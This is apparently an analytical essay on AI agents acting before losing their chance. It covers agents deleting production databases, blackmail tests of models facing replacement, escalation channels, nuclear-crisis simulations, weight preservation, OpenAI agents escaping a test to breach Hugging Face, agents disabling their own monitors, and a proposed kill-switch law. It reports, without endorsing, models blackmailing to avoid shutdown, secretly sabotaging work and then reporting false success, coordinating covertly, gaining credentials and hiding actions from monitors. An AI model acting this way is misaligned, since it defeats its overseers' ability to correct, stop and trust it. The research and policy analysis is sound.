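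Delegation can look safer than it is when the same error can delete both the data and its backups. In the earlier delegation example, handing over a task was worth 1, and the agent made a serious error 2 per cent of the time. Suppose one in ten of those errors deletes the whole database and its backups, a loss of 1,000, while the developer can undo the others 99 times in 100. The overall chance of recovery is still 0.89, which looked comfortably high in the earlier example. But the expected loss is now about 2, which is more than the gain of 1, so the task is not worth delegating.

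An offsite copy that works 99 times in 100, with a recovery cost of 50, reduces the expected loss to about 0.15. Delegating the task then makes sense again, even though the agent is just as likely to delete the database.

### Protecting the backup

Crane wanted services to demand a confirmation that an agent could not complete, such as a reply to a text message. Commenters on Hacker News doubted that simpler confirmation prompts would help, because an agent that tries to delete something will also type "yes" or make a second request. They proposed limiting what the agent's credentials allow. When Crane suggested that every destructive action should require a person, another commenter objected that this would prevent anyone from automating deletions, including routine clean-up.

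**Separate credentials.** A company can keep backups in an account that the agent's credentials cannot reach, preferably with another provider, so that one mistaken command cannot delete both the data and the copies. The company has to pay for extra storage and data transfer, and manage a second set of credentials. If it has to restore from the backup, it loses whatever changed since the last copy. A backup password left where the agent can find it, like the PocketOS token, would give little protection.

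**Delayed deletion.** Railway now queues a deletion for 48 hours and emails the owner a link to cancel it. The only direct cost is two more days of storage, but the delay can be confusing. In meirelon's *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer saw a deleted volume still listed and kept repeating the command. Delay also conflicts with privacy when someone wants their personal data erased promptly.

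A delay on deleting volumes does not protect against every kind of deletion either. In another Railway thread, docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had lost bookings and financial records to a command run inside the database. The delay would not have helped, because the volume was still there. Someone replied in the thread that this was a very different case from PocketOS.

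**Copies that nobody can alter.** Some storage services let nobody, including the owner, change or delete a file before a set date. This protects the file from a thief or an agent that has obtained the owner's credentials. However, the owner must pay for the file until that date and cannot remove personal data that should not have been in it. Copies also preserve unnoticed mistakes, so the owner has to keep each copy for longer than it takes to notice one. The same limit applies to Replit's seven-day history, although it is not this kind of storage. If a customer on that plan discovers on the eighth day that an agent has been corrupting records, the history no longer contains a clean version.

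A company can test its backups by restoring them to a spare system and timing how long it takes. The test uses staff time and computing power, and it creates a second copy of customers' data that also needs protecting. It also has to simulate the right failure. If PocketOS had restored a backup while the original volume was intact, the test would have succeeded and created false confidence. A test that treated the volume as lost would have exposed the problem, and might have led someone to ask Railway about offsite copies before the Saturday morning when customers were waiting.

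Of these measures, only a drill directly tests people's beliefs about what they can recover. A Replit user who had run one would also have known that rollback covered the database, whatever the agent said later.

### What the customers did next

Both companies were delegating routine work, so their later behaviour says little about preemptive autonomy.

Lemkin went back to Replit the day after reporting the deletion, before the new safeguards arrived, though with less enthusiasm. Tom's Hardware reported at the time that he would not trust it with further projects. SaaStr then advised companies to keep agents out of production by default and use them mainly for prototypes and less critical apps. Replit's separate databases had already restricted the agent's access to live data, so Lemkin did not have to do it himself. But SaaStr later described 125 days in which he used AI agents to build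 more than ten production apps, and people had used those apps over 750,000 times.

Crane told Leib that he would "absolutely use it every day for everything we're doing", but admitted that people did not fully understand the risks. His post advised Railway's customers to check what their tokens allowed and whether they had another copy of their data. At least one other customer added a separate backup after reading the post, according to a reply in sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. Others in the thread wanted tokens with narrower permissions.

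These cases suggest that after a bad scare, people will limit an agent's access, improve their backups and keep delegating. That fits the delegation rule, but the evidence is limited. Lemkin and Crane were both enthusiasts who spoke publicly about their experience, and someone who quietly gave up on agents would not appear in these sources. Access limits and better recovery were also introduced together, so we can't tell which made continued delegation acceptable. Lemkin's quick return suggests that neither was essential for him, though by then he knew that rollback worked.

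Companies that sell developer tools have an interest in developers continuing to delegate work to AI agents. Madden (2026) used *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* to promote a new version of Prisma, a database tool, that has no reset command for an agent to misuse. The same day, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live environment for a test one and destroyed the live database. The developer had given it unrestricted permissions, and the backups saved only part of the data.

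## AI models threatened with replacement or given a deadline

Since 2025, researchers have run experiments that put AI models in the position of the threatened leader. They tell a model that somebody is about to replace it, or that a game will end on a certain turn, and record whether it does something drastic first. A model may choose as though replacement will end its only chance to pursue a goal. If so, the rule for acting early implies that drastic action should be less likely when the model can have its case reviewed beforehand, or is promised that somebody can restore it afterwards. The rule only compares choices, so it can apply whether or not the model feels anything like fear.

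### The blackmail scenario

Aengus Lynch and colleagues published the best-known of these tests with Anthropic in June 2025. In the test, a model handling email for a fictional company reads messages showing that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from every leading developer threatened to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent, according to Fortune (2025).

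*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes some of the reasoning that models wrote before making such threats. One model, assigned to serve American interests, wrote that being decommissioned "would permanently end that capability". In the rule's terms, it faced a large *L* and had no fallback.

The reasoning may matter less than that interpretation suggests. Kutasov and colleagues, who work on Anthropic's safety training, concluded that the main cause was a gap in that training. Most of the safety examples for the Claude 4 models were chats in which the model used no tools. They think that when a model could send emails by itself, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI character in fiction might.

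Two of their results support this. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story was not named Claude. They also trained a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail and the threat in the test stayed the same. So a model's behaviour can change a great deal without anyone offering it a fallback.

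### How newer models behave

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0 per cent on Anthropic's tests of this kind, and the company has used the new training methods on every model it has released since. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also almost never blackmail anyone in the scenario. But some 2026 models from Google and DeepSeek still make the threat in most runs.

A low score can be misleading, because a developer can train a model on situations that closely resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples in which an AI declined a similar temptation, but this reduced its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for declining reduced it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1 per cent.

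A very different set of examples, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the model advised them, worked as well as the larger set with about 1/28 of the text. It also improved behaviour more broadly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on close imitations of the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the test.

The scenario has therefore lost much of its value as a test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which tested a prompting method for ethical reasoning, reran the blackmail scenario and a second one about corporate espionage. Before the test, the researchers predicted that the method would reduce harmful actions. They also planned for the possibility that the models would behave well without it, in which case the test could not show whether the method worked. The models refused clearly in the espionage scenario. In the blackmail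 scenario, some answers hit a length limit partway through what looked like a refusal. *Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a real test will need "harder, less-public scenarios".

### Do the models know it is a test?

Models sometimes write that a scenario looks artificial, but they may also detect this without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for turning a model's internal activity into readable text. One copy of the model describes the activity in words, and another tries to reconstruct it from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction.

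Anthropic applied this method to runs of the blackmail test in which Claude had declined to blackmail anyone and had not mentioned a test. The descriptions still included statements such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In a separate test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs of suspicion 16 per cent of the time, compared with under 1 per cent in ordinary conversations. Claude never voiced any suspicion in that test.

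The method sometimes invents details, such as phrases that are not in the conversation, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them in other ways. The gap between 16 per cent and under 1 per cent is stronger evidence than any single description, because it would be hard to explain if the method produced talk of tests at random.

Models differ in how often they voice suspicion that they are being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more often than earlier models. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, found the opposite trend at OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol voiced such suspicions in 16 per cent of samples from alignment tests, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may suspect a test less often, or it may just mention its suspicions less often.

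Many 2026 models decline to blackmail anyone in this scenario, and at least some of them probably recognise it, but that does not show that they decline because they recognise it. To find out, researchers would need to reduce the models' suspicion without changing anything else, or build a scenario convincing enough not to arouse it.

A model that suspects it is being tested can still misbehave. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a simulated research project that they had ethical objections to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro said it suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the project in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight.

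### Giving the model somewhere to take its case

Companies worry that trusted employees will misuse their access under pressure. One remedy is to give them a legitimate way to raise the problem, such as a grievance procedure. Gomez tested the same idea on AI models in *Adapting Insider Risk mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, published by Wiser Human.

Gomez ran the blackmail scenario on ten models and changed only what they read, adding an escalation channel, a compliance bulletin or both. In the strongest version of the channel, a report from the model guaranteed a pause and an independent review. The study reportedly covered 66,600 samples and found the following average blackmail rates.

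| What the model was given | Average blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| No mitigation | 38.7% |
| A bare prohibition | 14.59% (reported) |
| A simple escalation channel | 5.92% (reported) |
| A channel with a guaranteed pause and independent review | 1.21% (reported) |
| The same channel plus a compliance bulletin | 0.85% |

Wiser Human's announcement gives only the first and last of these rates, so the three in between are less certain. The fall from the first rate to the last is very large, and the main findings held for all ten models.

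An escalation channel lets the model make its case to a human reviewer before the replacement goes ahead, but the reviewer keeps the authority to decide. If this is enough to prevent blackmail, it is a safeguard that is easy to add. Wiser Human presents it as one layer of protection, to use alongside monitoring and better training.

### Did the channel remove the threat or send a signal?

The channel might have worked by removing the threat, so that the model no longer had to act before it lost the chance. Or it might have worked by showing the model what the company expected, since an official procedure for raising concerns implies that the company is watching and that employees there don't resort to blackmail.

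If the reported rates are right, signalling could explain much of the result. The bare prohibition offers the model nothing, yet it reduced blackmail nearly two-thirds as much as the strongest channel did on its own, and the simple channel reduced it 87 per cent as much. The guarantee still seems to have mattered, because blackmail was about five times as common with the simple channel as with the guaranteed one.

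The rule also gives some reason to doubt that removing the threat fully explains the drop in blackmail. The reviewer may well agree with the executive, in which case the replacement goes ahead. If the model thought it had a 50 per cent chance of winning the review, *s* would be only 0.5. In the earlier example, a fallback with that reliability raised the threshold for acting early only from 0.17 to 0.29. A model that followed the rule should still have blackmailed fairly often, but the blackmail almost disappeared.

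The best reply is that blackmail also has downsides, and a model with an official channel risks losing its chance to be heard if it makes threats. If so, the channel would raise both *C* and *s*, and might work without any signal.

Better-designed experiments could separate these explanations. The simplest would give each model one of four versions of the scenario.

| | No official procedure | An official procedure for raising concerns |
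|---|---|---|
| **Replacement goes ahead today** | The original threat | A signal without relief: the company will read the report next month |
| **Replacement postponed** | Relief without a signal: a supplier has delayed the new system | Both |

If the threat drives the blackmail, an accidental delay should reduce the blackmail even though nobody mentions rules or reporting. If expectations matter more, the reporting procedure should reduce it even when the report will arrive too late to help. The messages would need to be similar in length and tone, since a long, reassuring email might itself affect the result.

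A second experiment could vary the odds that a review would overturn the decision, by telling the model that past reviews had overturned 1%, 50%, or nearly all decisions. The threat-removal explanation predicts that blackmail will fall as these odds rise, with much of the drop coming when reversal is almost certain. The signalling explanation predicts roughly the same rate of blackmail each time.

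Both experiments need a model that still blackmails when nobody offers it anything. The newest Claude and OpenAI models would almost never blackmail in any of the four versions. Claude Sonnet 4 is a better candidate because its main training took place before Anthropic published the scenario.

### When the answer is no

Gomez's experiment measured whether models used the channel instead of blackmail. A harder case is a model that has already lost the review. Lynch and colleagues came closer to this case with a simulated research project in which the model had objected twice to an experiment on ethical grounds. The project leader then told the model that the decision was final and restricted where it could post. The experiment was due to start that night.

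Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one run, it arranged for the experiment to have no effect and then reported success. It admitted this only when the project leader asked direct questions. The other 11 models interfered secretly in only one of 220 runs. But open interference was common. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs and told the team.

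These results can't show that closing off the discussion caused the interference, because no version of the simulation left the discussion open. Lynch and colleagues also deliberately searched for situations in which models misbehave, and they warn against using the rates to rank models. Still, the simulation shows the weakness of relying on an escalation channel alone. A model that uses the channel will sometimes get an answer it doesn't want, and it then faces the same situation with less time and no legitimate options left.

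If the channel paused an AI agent's replacement after every complaint, the agent could delay replacement indefinitely by complaining. A company could instead allow one review with a fixed time limit, and let its staff shut the agent down immediately in an emergency. Wiser Human also worries that long-running agents might report selectively to discredit people who could later threaten the agents' autonomy. Reviewers would need to check an agent's claims independently, as they would an employee's.

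### Nuclear crises with a deadline

A threatened model can lose its chance to act because somebody replaces it or because time runs out. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), of King's College London, studied models in simulated nuclear crises. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer ones have since replaced. Each pair met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Nine games had no explicit deadline, though they stopped after 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline written into the scenario, so the models knew which turn would be the last.

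The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each turn had three stages:

1. The model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's intentions.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could be different.

Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score, but the models saw only the descriptions. Nuclear posturing and similar signals started at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of a strategic strike at 850. Full strategic nuclear war scored 1,000. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

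| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Median peak score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | About 850 in both |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 175 without a deadline, 900 with one |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | Varied widely |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when given a deadline. Without one, it usually signalled and showed restraint, and its opponents learned to take advantage. It used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. In one of these, it spent most of the crisis doing less than it had threatened. On turn 19, shortly before the deadline, it chose a large nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted a conventional attack. The accident rule turned the campaign into all-out war.

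GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in one other game, also by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, and Claude never reached it. No model in any of the 21 games chose even the smallest concession on the list.

This looks like the pressure to act before losing the chance. A player who is behind on the last turn has no later turn to recover in, and so has nothing like a fallback. Payne suggests that training on human ratings had given GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, and that time pressure could overcome it. Payne therefore recommends testing models with and without deadlines.

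### What 21 games can show

GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models, and all six wins came in the eight games with a deadline. If the wins had been distributed at random among the 12 games, this would happen about 3 per cent of the time, and an equally lopsided result in either direction would occur about 6 per cent of the time. The result is suggestive, but the calculation treats the games as independent, which probably overstates the evidence because the same two opponents appear repeatedly.

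The larger problem is that Payne did not run the same crisis with and without a deadline. The table shows GPT-5.2's peak scores in each kind of crisis.

| Crisis | Deadline? | GPT-5.2's peak scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rising and declining powers | No | 175–450 |
| Credibility of an alliance | No | 125–250 |
| Competition for resources | Yes | 450–725 |
| Military standoff | Yes | 850–950 |
| Survival of the regime | Yes | 725–1,000 |
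| Fear of a first strike | Yes | 950–1,000 |

A leader who fears a first strike has a reason to escalate with or without a deadline. Escalation peaked much lower in deadline games about resources than in those about a feared first strike, so the subject of the crisis probably mattered too. Payne acknowledges in a footnote that the study cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the subject, but argues that the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadline the more likely cause. That's a reasonable guess for GPT-5.2, since even its mildest deadline games escalated at least as far as its most extreme games without one. The argument is weak for models in general, because Claude escalated about as far either way.

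Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline, as one would expect if players gambled at the last moment, but the other half ended well before it.

A game that stops at the deadline also leaves out the aftermath. The winner never has to govern a country after a nuclear war, so the lasting harm that should make *C* enormous doesn't affect play. A person playing a board game might also take a wild chance on the last turn.

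A more informative study would run each crisis many times with and without a deadline, keeping everything else the same. It could add a third version in which the losing side can still appeal to a mediator or reopen talks after the deadline. If GPT-5.2 escalated less in that version than with a final deadline, this would be direct evidence that a later chance to act reduces the pressure to act now.

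### Preserving retired models

On 4 November 2025, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of every model it used heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a company that keeps them can run the model again, so the promise gives Anthropic's models something like a later chance. The commitment is voluntary and separate from any legal duty to keep weights.

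Anthropic gave four reasons:

- Some Claude models had taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.
- Some users value particular models, even when newer ones are more capable.
- Researchers can still learn from old models.
- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which the company called the most speculative reason.

Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences about future models, though it did not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were generally neutral about its retirement but included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a model. Anthropic acted on both. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to the company's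 *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

Stored weights are a checkpoint of the model, but they don't make it a fallback authority, because a stored model makes no decisions and nobody has to obey it. Keeping the weights also benefits people, who can bring back an old model if its replacement turns out badly.

### Does the promise change behaviour?

Anthropic's announcement reports no experiment on this. Its main evidence is that Claude Opus 4, in fictional tests, strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means and did harmful things only when it had no other options. This is better evidence for giving a model other options, as Gomez did, than for thinking that storing the weights would help, because the tests did not offer storage as an alternative.

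The promise about weights also cannot explain the later fall in blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out five weeks before the announcement, and its blackmail rate was already close to zero. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the improvement since Claude 4 to changes in training, and their experiments reduced blackmail without any such promise.

The promise also does not match the reasoning in the blackmail test. The model that wrote about serving American interests was concerned with a goal, which it could not advance from storage. Anthropic has left open the possibility of running old models again but has not committed to it. For such a model, storage leaves *s* close to zero. A replacement that pursued the same goal would do more to remove the motive for blackmail, even if the company deleted the old weights. Anthropic noted that Opus 4 argued for its survival especially when the replacement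 did not share its values.

A model would also have to know about the promise and rely on it. Soviet leaders could learn about Perimeter in private, but a model can learn of Anthropic's commitment only from its training data or prompt. Even then, the model might be working in a simulation in which a different company plans to wipe it.

### The case against such guarantees

*Model weight preservation*, an essay on the ethics of digital minds, considers Anthropic's commitments a good precedent. It finds the case for storing weights as a direct benefit to models weaker and more philosophically difficult than it may first appear, but suggests ways to strengthen that case.

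Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* raises a more practical objection. If Anthropic finds that a model has become dangerously good at designing biological weapons or at improving itself, the company should be able to destroy it very quickly, and Haggstrom pictures data centres with petrol in the sprinklers. Haggstrom concludes that Anthropic should then break its promise to preserve the weights, because keeping them might be reckless when an outsider could steal them or the AI could copy them elsewhere.

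Secure offline storage would reduce the risk of theft while keeping the promise, but it would not remove the risk, and a company in an emergency may not have time to arrange it. Anthropic could instead add an exception for dangerous models to the commitment. That would be more honest than a promise the company ought to break, but it would weaken the reassurance where it matters most, because the models best able to resist a shutdown are also the most likely to fall under the exception. A model that behaved as though it wanted to survive would then have a reason to be safe, but also a reason to hide evidence that it was dangerous.

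Anthropic's third reason may be the strongest argument for keeping the commitment in ordinary cases. Storage costs little, and old models are useful for studying how models respond to the threat of replacement. Researchers could tell Claude Sonnet 4 that the company will delete its weights, store them, or store them and later run the model again with the same goal. Comparing the blackmail rates would show whether storage alone makes a difference. The newest Claude models would probably refuse to blackmail anyone in all three versions, so researchers can run this experiment only if someone has kept the older model.

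## Stopping a frontier model: OpenAI's 30-minute rule and the AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then changed its rules for stopping its models, and two members of Congress proposed letting the government order a shutdown.

The agents were taking a test of how well they could exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had left off the safeguards that its customers' versions have, and it relied on isolation to contain them. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and agents that were stuck on these looked for answers elsewhere. They left each other messages on an internal software service, reached the internet through it, and attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might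 hold the solutions. The break-in did not improve their scores, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman who had demanded answers from the company, wrote that about 1,200 agents had coordinated through the message board, that about 700 had joined the attack, and that none of the agents had alerted a human.

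### The warnings OpenAI missed

The dates below come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that an intruder has taken control of the software service, and take it offline |
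| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down the whole family of research models |
| 29 July | Staff find one more version still running and shut it down |

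On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff investigated an alarm and correctly concluded that agents were using the service to pass messages and move through the network, but they let the test continue. This was the opposite of the mistake that false alarms in nuclear history tempted people to make, which was to act on an attack that was not happening.

Casar wrote that OpenAI had allowed its tests to continue after the alerts of both 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI's dates suggest that it paused them briefly after the second alert. Staff repaired the weakness they had found, removed the agents' credentials and restarted the tests within two days. The pause did little good because OpenAI ended it before finding out what had happened. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board, although colleagues had seen an agent using it in May.

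### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since connected its monitors, which are AI systems that read a model's written reasoning and actions, to an alarm that can page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects the teams on call to pause the flagged activity if they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive", according to the technical report. The company's shorter account limits this expectation to the most severe alerts.

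Under the rule, someone has to justify letting the activity continue, whereas on 27 June someone had to justify stopping it. Suppose that after half an hour the staff think there is only a 5 per cent chance that an alert is real. They can't rule it out, so they should pause. By the report's earlier rule, pausing is the better choice if letting the activity run threatens at least 19 times as much harm as the pause would cause. That seems reasonable for an internal test, where a needless pause wastes some computing time and a missed alarm could mean another break-in.

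Like OpenAI's rule, launch on warning commits people to act on an unconfirmed alarm within about half an hour. But nobody can recall a missile, while OpenAI can restart a paused test the same afternoon, so the pause is closer to sending up the recallable bombers. The pause also leaves people with more to decide afterwards, whereas a president who launches has already made the most important decision.

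The rule would not necessarily have stopped the test on 27 June. Staff could not have called the alert false, because they had confirmed the activity behind it, but they might have classed it as less than severe. The 30-minute limit would not have applied then. OpenAI is now writing down which kinds of behaviour must go to senior staff, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, and these definitions may matter more than the length of the time limit.

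OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, leaving ample time for a 30-minute decision. But OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so a different kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test.

The monitors also depend on models writing down what they are thinking. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning. The 30 minutes begin only when somebody gets an alert, so the rule doesn't help with behaviour that the monitors miss.

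### Letting software stop the work

OpenAI wants to go further than the current rule, with a stated "end goal" of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It repeated this goal in a letter to Casar and fellow House Democrat Doris Matsui, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). The technical report also describes an intermediate step for when nobody answers the page.

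| Arrangement | What happens if staff don't respond | Stage in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pause the activity unless they can show the alert is false | The activity continues | In use |
| Software ends a test if staff do not answer within a short time | The test stops | In development |
| Software shuts down severe cases by itself | The activity has already stopped | Long-term goal |

Under the second arrangement, OpenAI's system would stop the work if it could not reach anyone, and leave the next decision to whoever arrives. This would fill a gap in the current rule, which does nothing if the people on call are asleep. The Soviet Perimeter system, by contrast, passed on the power to fire when it lost contact with the leadership.

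The third arrangement is preemptive autonomy, because the software would act before a person had confirmed the threat. This could preserve people's authority if the agents might otherwise remove people's ability to stop them, although the usual objection is that it takes a decision away from people. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's own cloud systems. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. If agents can gain this kind of access, people who plan to take half an hour to decide may have less control by the time they do.

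An automatic stop protects human authority only if people can reverse it and the agents cannot. The software should preserve the stopped work so that people can inspect and resume it. The software should not be able to restart the work, because it would then control the whole decision.

Whether to wait for a person then depends on how much harm a real incident does in half an hour. Suppose nine in ten severe alerts are false and people can reliably tell which ones. For every ten alerts, stopping automatically would cause nine needless stops on average, while waiting for the check would let one real incident continue for half an hour.

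| Activity | Cost of a needless stop | Waiting for a person is better if half an hour of a real incident does less harm than |
|---|---|---|
| An internal test | 1 | 9 |
| A model that many businesses rely on | 50 | 450 |

So an alarm good enough to justify stopping a test may fall far short of justifying the shutdown of a public service. A hospital might be using the model to sort urgent messages, or a security team might be using it to fight an intrusion. An attacker who learned what triggers the shutdown might set it off to disable the defenders' tools.

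The timings from July support both sides. Almost 19 hours passed between an agent finding working Hugging Face credentials and agents first extracting secrets from the company's servers, so a person would have had plenty of time for a 30-minute check. Later that day, the agents took only 36 minutes to go from preparing an attack to running their own commands on those servers. A 30-minute check would barely have been fast enough, and OpenAI allows itself up to another 30 minutes to notify staff before the check begins.

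OpenAI already stops some of its customers' agents automatically. *Misalignment monitoring*, its guide for developers, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can end a conversation when it finds a possible problem. According to the guide, the system can flag legitimate work and miss real problems. It also runs slightly behind the agent, so the agent may complete a harmful action before it is stopped, and stopping it does not undo the action.

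The guide also says there is no general way to resume a conversation the system has stopped. The customer has to compare what the agent did with what it was meant to do, then presumably start again. This hardly matters for a short task. But an agent that has spent a day moving a company's records may leave half of them in the old system and half in the new one, so stopping it over a false alarm does much more damage than pausing it would. Saving a checkpoint before each stop would reduce the damage, although it could not take back anything the agent had already sent.

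### Agents that turned off the alarm

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened the monitoring meant to catch them. Neither happened during a hacking test. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) and The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) give the details.

On 3 October, an agent using GPT-6.1 Sol turned off automatic alerts to the security team while repairing a testing system. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the company's chat app, and it treated that instruction as a reason to turn off the alerts. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that an agent using GPT-6 Astra, while copying code from another project, had removed a program's monitor to make the two versions match. The agent then told the programmer that it had not removed the monitor.

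OpenAI says both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then read routine instructions as permission to weaken them. It suggests this could be "benign" over-persistence but admits it has no satisfying explanation. It also found several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off.

An agent's motive makes little difference to whether the fallback is independent. An agent could disable the alarm during an ordinary coding job. If the security team gets no alert, the 30 minutes never begin. An automatic shutdown that relied on the same alert would also fail, however quickly it could act.

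These cases don't show that all of OpenAI's monitoring has this weakness. OpenAI found out about both, and it says it is making monitoring harder to disable. The obvious fix is to run the monitor from an account that the agent cannot change, and to treat silence from the monitor as an alarm. This check can raise false alarms, as NORAD's test messages did in June 1980, but they are acceptable when people can restart whatever it stops.

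### What the bill would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. It would also let the secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, order them to stop those systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach.

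The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that offers such a system to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts purely personal, academic or non-commercial use. The secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after.

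Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
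- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without permission.

The secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that a covered incident "has occurred". This requirement resembles Eisenhower's condition for retaliation more than launch on warning. The emergency power is narrower than Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports the bill, described. He said the bill would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". An order could still come before anyone was hurt, because three of the four kinds of incident require no deaths or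 damage.

**Graduated measures.** An order must be proportionate to the incident. The secretary must also consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to be able to take milder steps when there is a credible risk of an incident, such as slowing the model down, restricting one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. Moving the work would do the most to limit the harm from a false alarm, because customers could carry on while investigators checked, but the bill only requires the secretary to consider this option.

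An earlier version may also have the same fault. In July, OpenAI also stopped the models derived from its research model. One of the agents' intrusions into OpenAI's systems came from a different model that used material left behind by earlier agents. A backup from another developer would be more independent, but customers would need to test it on their own work beforehand.

A company ordered to shut down a model would have to keep the model's weights and records of its activity. OpenAI did much the same in July, when it moved the research model's weights into restricted storage. The requirement is meant to help investigators, and it also makes the shutdown reversible. Anthropic's promise to preserve its models, by contrast, was partly for the models' sake. The requirement would apparently apply even if a company thought its model was too dangerous to store.

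**Appeals.** The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Stopping the model before hearing the company's objections makes sense if the stop is brief, but the bill sets no expiry date for an order, so a company that had shown the alarm to be false might still have to wait for a court.

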